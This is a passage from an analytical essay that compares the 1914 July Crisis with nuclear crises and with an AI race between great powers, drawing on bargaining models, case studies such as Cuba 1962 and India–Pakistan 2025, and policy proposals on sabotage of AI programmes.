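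Misread intentions and strength rank third. Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams in the early hours of 30 July show that he changed course when he learned something new, which is about as close as the crisis comes to a test of whether misreading mattered. War plans that narrowed the political choice rank fourth. They explain why the war reached Belgium and Britain so quickly, but not why governments chose to fight.

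The mobilisation race ranks fifth. It took up most of the last three days and probably ended any remaining chance of mediation, but by then Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia, and Germany had accepted the risk of a European war three weeks earlier. The trigger, which no great power controlled, ranks sixth. It started the crisis, but the powers had survived several earlier crises, and Vienna had ample time to choose its response.

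The last factor is that people underestimated the cost of war. Many in 1914 expected an easy victory, which may have helped governments win public support. But Moltke, who pressed for war as hard as anyone in Berlin, did not expect one.

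## Nuclear weapons

Moltke could foresee a ruinous war and still press for one because he thought Germany might win. Nuclear weapons have largely taken that hope away from the great powers, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that a crisis between them would end as the July Crisis did. The United States, Russia and China each have a second-strike capability, meaning they could retaliate with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Their leaders know this, so they will not knowingly take a step that is likely to end in general war.

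In *1914 Revisited?* (Project Syndicate, 2014), Nye compared nuclear weapons to a crystal ball that shows leaders what their world would look like after escalation. He wrote that the emperors of 1914 might have been more prudent if they could have foreseen losing their thrones by 1918.

Fearon's bargaining model shows how large the effect should be. In the earlier example, the two states' losses from fighting were 0.1 and 0.15 of the value of what they disputed. In a nuclear exchange, each might lose a hundred times that value. Both would then be better off with any settlement than with war, even one that gave the other side everything, and striking first would gain nothing unless it prevented most of the retaliation.

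The argument could still fail if one state became able to disarm another, if leaders went to war despite foreseeing the consequences, or if war began without anyone knowingly choosing it.

### Who can retaliate

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

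| State | Deployed | In storage | Total usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

An American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, usually with four or five warheads each, so one submarine that escaped an attack could destroy dozens of cities. Russia also has missile submarines, as well as many missiles on trucks, so neither country could sensibly hope to disarm the other.

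China could lose fewer weapons and still be able to retaliate. Kristensen and Korda think it stores most of its warheads separately from their missiles, though a few may now be on submarines at sea. Its six missile submarines carry 72 missiles. It also has about 130 truck-mounted intercontinental launchers, which can move and hide, and hundreds of new fixed silos. The debate over a disarming strike is therefore mostly about whether the United States could one day carry one out against China.

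### Could AI guide a disarming strike?

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals.

The Belfer Center summary *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* compares an American submarine-launched warhead of 1985, which had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, with a current one, which has about a 90 per cent chance. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive on average at the 1985 rate and about two at today's. Even at today's rate, the attacker would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200.

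Mobile missiles are harder to attack than fixed ones. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's. Armies now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process the data much faster. AI mainly helps with the processing, which involves picking out a few trucks from a huge number of images and signals. Submarines can be vulnerable too. Lieber and Press note that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. But they also admit that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, and they expect the strongest powers to keep their arsenals safe while weaker ones struggle. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press's article gave no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines were at risk.

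Fearon addresses the AI version of the claim in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but Fearon uses the term for everything from present systems to machines far more intelligent than any human. He argues that none of them is likely to make a disarming strike safe to attempt.

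One reason Fearon gives is the complexity of such a strike. The attacker must destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people must work as intended. If success required a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, all of them would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. An attacker could tolerate some failures but could not know how many to expect, because nobody can rehearse the strike under real conditions. AI could improve the simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether its forecasts were better or only more persuasive.

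The defender can also respond with decoys, which are cheap and multiply the number of objects an attacker must track. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer's power. A worried state could also put missile submarines in a large lake, or hide small nuclear devices in the enemy's country in advance. Similar methods would defeat a perfect missile shield, because a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. Russia's answer to American missile defence includes Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon acknowledges that he has no answer to an AI that could secretly control the minds of officers or presidents, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's main worry.

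Fearon argues convincingly that a leader who ordered a disarming strike would be risking the country's cities on an untested plan. Even a vulnerable arsenal may therefore deter an attack. Some analysts cited in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, make this argument. If one in a hundred of China's warheads survived and reached the United States, they could destroy six cities.

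Fearon's argument is less reassuring about how the defender would behave. Chinese generals have to plan for American abilities that they cannot inspect, and they will probably assume greater abilities than he does. They could load warheads onto missiles early in a crisis, disperse the trucks, or prepare to fire as soon as their satellites detect an attack. According to the US Department of Defense, China is already building the warning system it would need for that last step. American officials would then see Chinese forces preparing for nuclear war and might not know whether the motive was fear. Fearon thinks fear on both sides during an intense crisis is a more likely danger than a planned strike. AI could therefore reduce crisis stability without making a disarming strike possible. The same fear might tempt a state to attack its rival's AI programme.

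### Foreseeing disaster

Moltke's example shows that Nye's crystal ball cannot deter leaders merely by showing them something terrible. Moltke foresaw a war in which Germany could suffer dreadfully and still beat France and Russia. Until an enemy had beaten the German army, it could do only limited harm to German cities. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that nuclear weapons had ended this protection, because a state can now destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army. The damage would also come within hours instead of over four years. The leaders who chose war would be among the first to suffer, whereas Wilhelm II lost his throne but lived in a country house in the Netherlands until 1941.

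Few people today doubt that a nuclear war would be catastrophic. In 1914 Moltke was pessimistic about a war, but others predicted victory within weeks, and a leader could believe whichever forecast he preferred. No serious general now tells a president that a nuclear war would be short, with few losses.

Two kinds of leader might still not be deterred. One expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, if he loses a conventional war. Lieber and Press predict in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that deterring nuclear use during conventional wars will be much harder than most analysts believe, since a losing government could use a few weapons to force its enemy to stop. The other believes that nuclear war is coming anyway. Foreseeing the destruction gives him a reason to strike first, because he could destroy some of the enemy's missiles before they are fired.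 Sazonov's argument to the Tsar on 30 July had the same form.

### Cuba, October 1962

Nye thinks leaders' ability to foresee the devastation of a nuclear war, which he calls the crystal ball effect, strongly influenced both sides in the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. That day he and most of his advisers favoured bombing them. He then deliberated in secret for six days and chose a naval blockade, which left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

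Kennedy's generals gave him the kind of advice that Joffre and Yanushkevich had given in 1914. They argued that the missiles would soon be ready, so every day of waiting made an attack more dangerous. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told him that a blockade was almost as bad as Munich. But an Air Force commander also told him that even a large raid might miss some missiles. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but this did not make losing a few cities acceptable.

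On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had expected to bomb the launch site if that happened, but he decided against it. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and secretly assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey. The generals of 1914 had feared that waiting would lose them the war, but Kennedy was able to wait because he feared war itself more than a poor start to it.

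On the same day, American destroyer crews dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer's later account, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo before his colleagues calmed him down. Fear of nuclear war had given Kennedy and Khrushchev time, but neither could speak to the captain. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

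### Competing in risk

Leaders who would not knowingly start a general war may still knowingly do things that make one slightly more likely, as the submarine illustrates. Schelling described nuclear crises as competitions in risk-taking. Fearon compares them to auctions in which two nuclear powers bid against each other in the risk they are willing to run. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, war resembled a wrestling match decided by size and strength.

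A calculation shows why running such a risk can look reasonable. Suppose a government considers nuclear war 100 times as bad as giving way. It will never choose nuclear war, but it may prefer standing firm to giving way as long as the risk of war is below 1 in 100. A rival that cares twice as much about the dispute will accept a risk of up to 2 in 100, and can win by pushing the risk above what its opponent will accept. Each government may be right that the crisis will probably end safely, but twenty such crises, each with a 1 in 100 risk, add up to about an 18 per cent chance of nuclear war.

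Conventional attacks can raise the risk of nuclear war further than either side intends. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and can reach American bases in the western Pacific. Kristensen and Korda think that a third of these launchers have a nuclear role. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would have good reasons to destroy DF-26s, and China's leaders might lose part of their nuclear force without knowing whether that was the aim. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) follows an earlier RAND study in calling this inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately takes an action without realising that its opponent will see it as crossing a line. Threats cannot deter this kind of escalation, because nobody has decided to escalate.

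### India and Pakistan, May 2025

If leaders believe that nuclear weapons make a full-scale war very unlikely, they may feel safer starting a small one. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox and usually credit it to a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. India and Pakistan are the standard example. They fought three wars before either had a nuclear arsenal, and another over Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons.

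On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and suggested the attack was a false-flag operation. India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus between the two countries, and Pakistan responded that diverting the water would be an act of war.

Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) reconstructs much of the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorists. Four were in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, including two in cities that many had thought too sensitive to attack. India did not target Pakistan's military and called its strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistan then appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. India had not attacked Pakistan's air defences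 first, possibly because doing so would have killed soldiers and undermined its claim to restraint. If so, a political choice weakened the military plan, whereas in 1914 military plans narrowed the political choices.

That night drones flew at about fifteen places in India. Pakistan denied sending them. When India struck Pakistani air-defence radars on 8 May and called this a response of "the same intensity", many Pakistanis therefore saw a new attack rather than a reply. The exchange grew somewhat the next night, when Pakistan launched missiles and drones against 36 locations, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*.

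The most dangerous stage came on the night of 9–10 May. India attacked Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is just over a mile from the body that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. Pakistan's foreign minister said the attack on Nur Khan left his country no choice but to retaliate. Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time. On the evening of 10 May, after diplomacy involving the United States, the two armies' directors of military operations agreed on a ceasefire over their hotline. Fewer than 200 people had died.

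Both halves of the paradox fit what happened. Neither side sent ground forces across the international border or piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and neither threatened nuclear use as openly as in many earlier crises. But India hit targets much deeper in Pakistan than it had after attacks in Kashmir in 2016 and 2019. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil, and McClafferty calls it the worst since the 1971 war.

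Analysts disagree about what the ceasefire proved. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries, and concluded that both sides had thought they could control escalation and had little reason to use nuclear weapons first. The Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how little reason there was, and they all knew that escalation had stopped when they judged it controllable. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, declared the strikes a "new normal" and said his country would not tolerate nuclear blackmail. Pakistan replied that its own strikes had shown there was no room for conventional war beneath the nuclear threshold. Each government can therefore go into the next crisis believing that the last one proved it right.

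Accounts also differ on how near the danger came. On 8 May the American vice president, J. D. Vance, called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he telephoned Modi after what CNN described as alarming intelligence. The *New York Times* linked American worry to the heavy fighting that night, but Clary points out that in CNN's chronology the worry came first. He suggests that the United States may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons, but nobody outside government knows. Clary also warned in the Reuters report that Pakistan may have seen the strike on Nur Khan as more dangerous than India intended. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, but that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

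This is only limited reassurance for Americans about a crisis with China. Clary thinks the United States played a major part in ending the fighting and was more effective than any other government, though India has denied that anyone mediated. If Clary is right, the crisis ended partly because a stronger country could talk to both sides, and there would be no such country in a crisis between the United States and China.

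### Guarantees to allies

Germany's blank cheque put its army at risk for Austria-Hungary. A nuclear power that promises to defend an ally, a policy called extended deterrence, also puts its own cities at risk. That ought to make nuclear powers more careful, but it also makes their promises harder to believe. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

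Glenn Snyder described how a patron that promises too little may lead an ally to fear abandonment and make its own arrangements, while one that promises too much may be dragged into the ally's quarrels. Khrushchev faced the second danger in Cuba. At the height of the crisis, Fidel Castro wrote urging him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded the island. Khrushchev was alarmed, and settled with Kennedy without consulting Castro.

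The United States has tried for decades to deter an attack on Taiwan without encouraging Taiwan to provoke a war. When it signed a defence treaty with Chiang Kai-shek's government there in 1954, Chiang also agreed in writing not to attack the mainland without American consent. The treaty lapsed in 1980, and the United States has since been vague about whether it would defend the island. In December 2003 President George W. Bush, with China's premier beside him, publicly criticised Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, for seeming willing to change the island's status on his own. Chen softened the wording of his planned referendum but held it anyway. Germany attached no comparable conditions to its support for Austria-Hungary in July 1914.

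American allies have rarely pulled the United States into a fight. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley examined U.S. military disputes from 1948 to 2010 and found only five in which an alliance might have drawn the country in, none of them clear-cut. Two of the five, in 1954 and 1995–96, were over Taiwan.

The same vagueness that restrains Taiwan could mislead Beijing, as Grey's vagueness misled Berlin in 1914. China's leaders may also think Washington would back down first, since Taiwan matters more to them. Chas Freeman, a former American diplomat, reported that a Chinese officer told him in the 1990s that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. Fearon adds that the first side to exploit AI in battle might be able to seize territory of secondary importance to a nuclear opponent. If Beijing thought Taiwan was of secondary importance to Washington,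 and Washington disagreed, nuclear weapons might not prevent fighting.

In one NATO case, a patron avoided an ally's quarrel. On 24 November 2015 Turkish fighters shot down a Russian bomber that, by Turkey's account, had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. Turkey asked for an emergency NATO meeting the same day. The other members declared their solidarity and called for calm, and Russia retaliated mainly with economic sanctions. Luxembourg's foreign minister later said that the alliance's guarantee applied only if a member was clearly attacked. Italy had used the same condition to stay out of the war in 1914.

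It is hard to say how far NATO's protection emboldened Turkey, which had its own reasons to defend its border and might have fired anyway. The effect on the other members is clearer, since none showed any wish to risk nuclear war over one aircraft. Backing an ally, the 1914 mechanism with the second-strongest evidence, should therefore be weaker between nuclear powers, as long as patrons decide case by case how much to help.

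Such caution leaves allies wondering whether they can count on help. Kristensen and Korda report that doubts about the Trump administration's commitment have led European governments to look for additional protection. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that their nuclear forces "can be coordinated" and that both countries would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads. If these arrangements grow, in a crisis Russia will have to guess how three governments would respond instead of mainly one.

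## Fear of a rival's coming lead

Germany's generals in 1914 feared what Russia would be able to do in 1917, whereas European governments today want French or British protection because of what Russia might do in the next crisis.

Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and then gone through a revolution, but it recovered faster than Berlin had expected. In the summer of 1914 its parliament approved the Great Programme, which would add nearly half a million men and many more guns to the peacetime army by 1917. France was lending Russia money to build railways towards the German border, and the railways worried the German staff at least as much as the extra soldiers did. Germany planned to attack France first and win in about six weeks, before Russia's army was ready, and every new Russian railway shortened the time Germany would have.

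On 12 May 1914 Moltke met Conrad at Karlsbad and told him that any delay reduced their chances, because Germany could not compete with Russia in numbers. Conrad had long argued for war sooner rather than later, and by one count he had proposed fighting Serbia twenty-five times in 1913 alone. After the assassination he was gloomier than Moltke. He recalled saying that war in 1908 or 1909 would have been a game with the cards face up, and that the odds would still have been fair in 1912 or 1913, but that now Austria-Hungary was staking everything on one card. He wanted to fight anyway, because he expected every later year to be worse.

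Bethmann Hollweg had come to hold a similar view. His secretary Kurt Riezler recorded in his diary for 7 July that the chancellor thought the future belonged to Russia, which grew and grew and lay on Germany like a nightmare. Some historians suspect Riezler rewrote those pages later, but the sentiment matches what Bethmann Hollweg admitted during the war.

Historians disagree about how much this fear explains, and Germany's restraint in 1905 is the best reason not to overstate it. Russia's army was then in Manchuria, its cities were in revolt, and Germany could have attacked France with little to fear from the east. Some men in Berlin wanted to use the chance, but Wilhelm and his chancellor settled for a conference. Expecting to decline did not by itself lead Germany to war, even when it had a much better opportunity than in 1914. By July 1914, the chancellor had come to share the generals'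 pessimism, and Germany now had an ally certain to fight.

Germany could also have tried to keep up. The historian Niall Ferguson has argued that it could have afforded a much larger army, but that its federal constitution and party politics kept taxes too low to pay for one. A government that can catch up, whether in armies or in AI, has less reason to fight.

### Why a falling chance of victory can lead to war

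In the earlier example from Fearon's bargaining model, A's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and fighting cost A 0.1. A's reason to fight is stronger if the later period lasts much longer than the present one. Suppose A gives the present a tenth of the weight and the future nine tenths.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and it keeps whatever it wins. If it waits, B can offer it everything for the present, which is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Later B will be stronger and need offer only what A could then get by fighting, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Waiting may therefore be worth as little as 0.28 to A, even if B concedes everything today, so A attacks.

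Both would do better if B could make a binding promise. A would accept peace if it were sure of about 0.44 in the later period. B would then end up with about 0.5 overall, against the 0.25 it can expect from war if fighting reduces its payoff by 0.15, as in the earlier example. B would gladly promise A that amount, but A could not rely on the promise.

The table changes one number at a time. In every row, B concedes everything now and drives the hardest bargain it can later.

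| Case | A fights now | A waits |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and war costs A 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| The same, but the present carries half the weight | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A's chance falls only from 0.6 to 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and war costs A 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The speed of A's decline matters as much as its size. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 came in ten steps of 0.03, B could concede enough at each step that A would never gain by fighting. A would also not gain by fighting if the cost of war were high enough. At a cost of 0.7, war is worth −0.1 to A, less than the 0 it would get from the worst settlement.

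The loss from a nuclear war would be far greater than 0.7, so the danger comes from attacks that leaders expect to stay small, such as sabotage of a rival's AI programme. If sabotage gave A the same benefit as war does in the table's first row, with the same loss of 0.1, A would gain 0.22 by acting. If A would lose 100 in a nuclear war, it should hold back unless it thinks the chance of escalation is below about 1 in 450.

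That is a strict limit, but it depends on what A expects if it waits. If A's leaders believe that falling behind would be ten times as bad as losing the whole dispute, they may accept a risk of about 1 in 10. Their beliefs about the rival's future power then matter far more than anything the rival has done so far.

### When leaders might attack an AI programme

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could produce such beliefs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). Leaders weigh what kind of shift in power they expect, how well preventive measures would work, how much they would lose by taking those measures, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes extreme demands that the rival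 might make once it is stronger, even if it never attacks.

In 1914, Moltke's expectations and circumstances all favored an early war. He expected the balance of power to shift heavily against Germany within three years, thought Germany could still win, did not face nuclear retaliation, and believed that war with Russia was coming anyway.

Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack over AI is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Leaders would also have to believe that force could stop the rival without causing a general war that would be just as bad for them. Burdette and Demelash write that such leaders "might roll the iron dice". Bethmann Hollweg used the same image on 1 August 1914, when he told the representatives of the German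 states that God must help them if the iron dice rolled.

Burdette and Demelash rate the probability of war as low in absolute terms because so many beliefs would have to coincide. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions but states the comparison in terms of preventive attacks, which may fall short of war.

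The bargaining model suggests why a state with a monopoly on AGI may be more likely to attack than a desperate laggard, although people usually imagine the reverse. The leader may have better weapons for a while, so it would lose less by attacking and be more likely to succeed. It also has an advantage to protect. The laggard has more to fear but is less able to do anything about it. Germany in 1914 resembled the leader more than the laggard, since it had the best army in Europe and expected to lose that position.

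The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a partial test of whether fear of a rival's coming gains leads to war. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme that was about to end its monopoly. It had few bombs at first, and a war would have exposed western Europe to the Soviet army. American leaders also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953, but it came the following month.

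The United States considered action against China's nuclear programme more seriously. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against it, but Khrushchev gave him no encouragement. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one a month later.

These cases support the low estimate, but in both, American leaders thought they could live with the result. Some advocates of an AI race describe a result that nobody could live with. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses that claim to argue against a race. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that artificial superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rivals who believed this would see an American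 superintelligence project as a threat to their existence and would have good reason to attack it before it succeeded. They might choose cyberattacks or conventional strikes, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons.

On this reasoning, a state can race safely only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, if it can keep the project secret, or if the race is so close that the rivals still hope to win. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible because such a project would be so large. If the gains from AI came gradually instead, other states could keep pace, and states would have little reason to race or to attack.

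The argument is a sound criticism of the advocates, but it relies on their assumption that AI can give one side a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that AI will provide that ability. Those doubts would ease fear of a rival's lead only if leaders shared them.

### Belief, uncertainty and speed

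Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Even if a disarming strike guided by AGI is technically infeasible, leaders who fear that a rival will soon be able to launch one may act to stop it.

In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players debated how American security would suffer if China reached AGI before any American company did. The more lasting and important players thought the first state's advantage would be, the more seriously they considered responses that might help American AI development but could destabilise relations with China. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's AGI had given it a lasting lead. Players do not bear the consequences of their choices, so the exercise is better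 evidence of how people reason about a rival's lead than of what a president would do.

Uncertainty about AI can calm leaders or alarm them, depending on what they are uncertain about. If they do not know whether AGI will bring a large military advantage, they have a good reason to wait, because an attack is sure to do damage and they may discover in a year that there was nothing to prevent. If they do not know how far a rival has got, waiting is more frightening, because they may learn of the rival's advantage only when it is too late to act.

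*Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) argues that if a state can see whether its rival is arming, it can deter the rival by threatening to attack. The threat works badly when the rival can arm in secret, because the rival may then be attacked even if it does not arm. The paper's main example is Iraq, which the United States and its allies invaded in 2003 largely to end weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

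Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while states are unsure of one another's abilities, intentions and limits. Her precedent is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would make the uncertain period a long one. She would therefore prefer AGI to develop quickly, as long as governments and rival companies can follow its progress through published tests, the computing power in use and similar signs.

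Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, fears the speed of AI progress. He predicts in his chapter that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies and governments competing at that pace will cut corners on safety and security, and the balance between states could change within weeks or months. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and hold talks about them. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this a pre-emptive war, but "preventive" is the better word because the rival need not be about to attack.

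The two disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times and partly because they have different dangers in mind. Kreps is right that misjudgment feeds crises, but openness deals with only half of the bargaining problem. Everyone could read about Russia's Great Programme, and Germany's generals treated its completion as a deadline for war. When a state fears what its rival will do once it is stronger, seeing clearly that the rival is gaining strength may confirm the fear.

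Faster development also turns many small steps into one large one, the change that makes war attractive in the table. Brundage has the stronger case on this question. Kreps concedes that a government might hide its progress while its rival disclosed everything, and a fast race would make hiding more tempting.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. As Delaney summarises the forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, states would use cyberattacks on a rival's AI data centres, or even physical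 strikes on computing and energy facilities, to stop it from racing ahead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state would know that a bid for a monopoly would bring sabotage, so neither would make one. The sabotage would range from covertly spoiling a model's training to physically destroying infrastructure. The proposal also calls for keeping advanced chips and dangerous abilities away from terrorists and for staying competitive in AI, but it relies mainly on the threat of sabotage.

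In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the threat of attack could deter a rival from investing. A state that expects an attack before its investment pays off has no reason to invest, so nobody has to carry out the attack.

The most detailed criticism is in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates it in a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress will rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state might also expect to reach superintelligence before an attack came and then be able to prevent it, which would give it a reason to go faster.

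Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would make both sides watch each other with near-paranoid attention and prepare to attack on ambiguous signs. He thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side knowing that it could not get away with a first strike. MAIM requires each side to stay ready to launch one. In 1914 the general staffs were similarly ready to attack, which left their governments less able to wait.

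The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker against the milder measures, since spoiling a training run would not require bombing a country. But small acts of sabotage mostly just delay a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. Covert sabotage also makes a poor deterrent, since a developer that mistakes it for a technical fault will not take it as a warning. Mueller notes a corresponding problem for the victim, whose threats of retaliation lose force when it cannot tell who attacked. The hardest problem seems to be the lack of a clear threshold. Both governments would have to recognise a bid for monopoly when they saw one, and each would have every reason to describe its own programme as ordinary progress.

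### Riding out the transition

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, in some fields well before others, and expects years to pass before scientific results turn into factories and weapons. If he is right, no single moment will offer either side total dominance. He reports that officials in Washington assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He suggests that the two countries improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Above all, he suggests that they make their societies harder to damage.

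Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, develop a related idea for the United States. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. They want to make America's AI industry resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little, and to develop counters to whatever new weapons a rival's AI might produce. Their priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it. They also want to leave future leaders as many options as possible, however AGI develops.

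Both parts of Rideout address the bargaining problem. Spreading out and protecting data centres makes an attack more expensive and less likely to succeed. Countermeasures reduce how much a rival's AI could shift the balance of power, so the United States would have less reason to attack a rival's programme. The difficulty is the expense and the time required. An opponent that sees data centres going underground may conclude that it must attack before the work is finished, as Germany's generals did about Russia's railways. It is therefore safest to build resilience before anyone thinks AGI is close.

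It also does nothing to reassure a weaker rival, which may see an American programme it cannot stop and a government that might use the results against it. Patell and Guest (2026) start from that fear in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They point out that a threat need not be technically possible to provoke an extreme response, and suggest that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. The weaker rival has B's problem in the bargaining model. Public statements will not solve it, but limits that would be slow or expensive to reverse might help.

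Katzke and Futerman think that informed leaders would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected the other side to do so. If they are right, reliable checks could be enough to prevent a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing how fast to develop AGI. When the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risks of hurrying, each country speeds up, even though both might do better by slowing down together. The countries in the model cannot attack each other. If they could, being far ahead would be less attractive, as MAIM's supporters hope, but only to leaders who expected an attack.

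### An army programme and an AI lead

German planners in 1914 could estimate how much stronger Russia would become, and by when. They knew roughly how many recruits it would call up each year and which railways it was building, and they expected its military build-up to be complete by 1917. American and Chinese leaders can count each other's data centres and chips to some extent, but they do not know how much military strength a better AI model will bring, or when.

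Figures can also mislead. The Tsar abdicated in March 1917, when the Great Programme was supposed to be nearing completion. His fall does not prove that German fears were groundless, because the war had worn out his army. But the generals could learn little from counts of men and railway lines about how long the Russian state would last.

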